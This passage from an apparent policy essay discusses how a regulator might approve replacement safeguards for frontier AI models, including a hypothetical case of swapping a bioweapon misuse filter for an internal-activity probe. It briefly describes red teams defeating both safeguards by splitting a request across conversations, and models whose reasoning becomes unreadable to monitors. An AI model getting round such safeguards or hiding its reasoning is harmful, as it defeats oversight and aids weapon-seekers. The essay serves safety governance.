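The body would also learn only about what applicants chose to submit. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which the model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for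 monitoring. An item-limited approval for a monitor could require its developer to report such a change in design, but only a general duty would also cover companies that had never applied.

### Secret evidence and experts who work for rivals

A body that publishes exactly how a safeguard works may help people defeat it. Publishing the evidence may also reveal a company's trade secrets or a method for making a weapon. Buhl and colleagues accept that safety cases may stay partly secret and that outsiders would then struggle to tell whether a regulator was reviewing them properly. They suggest that regulators could explain individual decisions, submit to audits and publish guidance on how they review safety cases.

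This would answer part of the objection. The public can judge whether a test was sensible without seeing every question in it, and a few outside reviewers could read the full file under a duty of confidentiality. But those reviewers need to understand the technology well, and most people with that knowledge work for a developer or may hope to.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form their own standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It might do useful work, but if it also approved safeguards, a newcomer would need the consent of the companies it hoped to compete with. They might use that power against it, as a competitor did to Hydrolevel. And if all three companies wanted to save money on the same safeguard, they might too readily approve a cheaper one.

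A first step would be to cap each interest group's share of the seats, as ASME does. A public body could go further and let rival developers comment on an application but not vote. The voters could come from universities and from the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. These institutes would need enough money to hire and keep good people. Schuett and colleagues treat building this expertise as urgent because officials who lack it have to rely on companies to explain their own safeguards.

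Secrecy and the shortage of independent experts make each other worse. If only a few people are allowed to see the evidence, the decision depends heavily on them, and outsiders are less likely to notice if one of them stands to gain from it. This is probably the most serious objection, because a faster process would not solve it.

### A hypothetical application: replacing a misuse filter

The following case is invented, including its figures. A standard lists a filter, a small separate model that reads each request and reply and blocks those that would help somebody make a biological weapon. Company A, a developer, wants to replace the filter with a probe, which is software that monitors the main model's internal activity and stops a reply when it detects a dangerous pattern. Company A claims that the probe is cheaper and harder to fool with disguised wording. The company applies for approval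 to a public body that has its own testing staff.

**Comparator.** The body compares the probe with the filter on the same model, with all other safeguards unchanged. It uses the filter described in the standard rather than the most recently approved substitute, so that protection can't decline slightly with each approval. It also requires 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests get through.

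**Evidence.** The body hires independent specialists to write dangerous requests that Company A has never seen. It has to decide how many to use. If the probe's true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a score only 5% of the time:

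(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tests with no failures. With one failure, the body would need about 4,740 tests for the same bound. If a specialist takes an hour to write and check each request, twenty specialists working 30 hours a week can produce 3,000 in five weeks.

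The probe stops all 3,000 requests and the filter misses six. If the two were equally good, the chance that all six misses would be the filter's would be (½)⁶, or 1 in 64, so the probe seems better on this evidence.

But the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to requests like those in the test, and real attackers choose their own. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, somebody who made 700 independent attempts would get through at least once with a probability of

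1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

After one success, the attacker can reuse and share the same wording, for which the failure rate may be close to 100%. Attackers also change their methods once they know the defences, so old tests become a poor guide to new attacks. The tests may not be independent either. If the specialists wrote 100 variations on each of 30 basic ideas, they may have the equivalent of only about 30 tests, and the bound would be 3/30, or 10%.

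The body therefore also hires two teams to attack both safeguards, with 200 hours for each. OpenAI similarly tested Astra in two ways, with jailbreaks from earlier testing and with new rounds of automated attacks. In the invented case, the teams defeat the filter after 60 hours and the probe after 25, by spreading a request over several conversations.

The probe is better against a fixed set of requests but worse against a determined attacker. The second result should count for more, since someone who wants to build a weapon is likely to be determined. The body asks for improvements, so Company A retrains the probe. The specialists write a fresh set of requests, and the probe again stops all of them. The two teams try new methods and now need 70 hours to defeat it. The body then approves the probe.

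**Conditions.** The approval covers one model, and only while Company A runs it on its own servers, because anyone with a copy of the model could remove the probe. Company A must run the filter alongside the probe for the first 60 days and report every request on which the two disagree. It must also offer rewards to people who find ways past the probe, and tell the body about each bypass within three days.

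The body publishes its decision, the reasons, the types of test, the results and the conditions. It withholds the dangerous requests, the successful attacks and the details of the probe, but lets outside reviewers see them in confidence. Other developers may use the same method once their own probes have passed the same tests. They can't rely on the first approval, because a probe trained on one model would not normally work on another.

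The approval expires after twelve months, or earlier if Company A makes the model substantially more capable or changes its architecture. Buhl and colleagues set a similar limit in their example safety case, which allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, plus some further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

The body may withdraw the approval if Company A can't close a known way past the probe within seven days, if new tests show a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, or if the company left important evidence out of its application. Company A must keep the filter installed so it can switch back the same day, which avoids the difficulty the EPA had with HFCs.

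Writing requests for five weeks, running the attacks and then repeating both might take three or four months in all. That is about as long as the FTC takes, but longer than the typical gap between one developer's models. Most of the work could be reused, though. The next applicant would need new requests, but the body would already have its test methods, conditions and specialists.

### Four alternatives

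A standards body could revise the whole list often. Everyone would then work from the same text, and the body could remove weak safeguards as well as add new ones. ASME's supplements of code cases show that frequent publication is possible, but agreement is harder because every revision involves all developers at once, including those with no interest in the new measure, and any of them may try to delay it. Frequent revision suits a safeguard that every developer needs, such as protection against a newly discovered attack, but it is a cumbersome way to approve one company's probe.

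Outcome-based rules would set a required result and leave the method to the developer. Both 2024 papers lean toward this approach. A developer could then use a new safeguard without approval, which would encourage it to look for better ones. But these rules depend on measuring the outcome, and the worst outcomes are too rare to measure. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a failure rate is below one per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Showing that a system meets the hypothetical limit of 1 in 10 million a year for a catastrophe would take about 30 million years of observation. Regulators who set such limits have to accept arguments about design instead of direct proof, so they again have to judge each developer's reasons. Outcome-based rules work better for less severe outcomes that testers can count, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter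 lets through.

Independent auditors could check safeguards for the regulator. They can work inside a company throughout the year, whereas an approval body sees mostly what an applicant sends it. ETSI (2026), one of the three official European standards organisations, has published a specification for assessing AI systems continuously, because it considers one-off audits no longer enough for systems that keep changing. Providers and auditors turn legal requirements into measurements that software can check, so they can detect a breach as it happens. ETSI designed the specification for the AI Act's high-risk systems, but regulators could use the same approach to learn that an approved safeguard for a frontier model had begun to fail.

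Auditors need criteria to audit against, however. They can report that a filter missed 2 in 1,000 requests, but somebody else must decide whether that is acceptable. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient. Auditing therefore works better as evidence for approvals than as a replacement for them.

The last alternative is to trust the judgement of developers, who know their models best and can change a safeguard overnight. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices match California's law and the EU's Code, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety.

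Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make developers spend too little on safety, because other people bear much of the harm if a model causes a disaster. One company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors or its own future managers. Outsiders can't easily tell a careful decision from a convenient one when the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides how much to publish.
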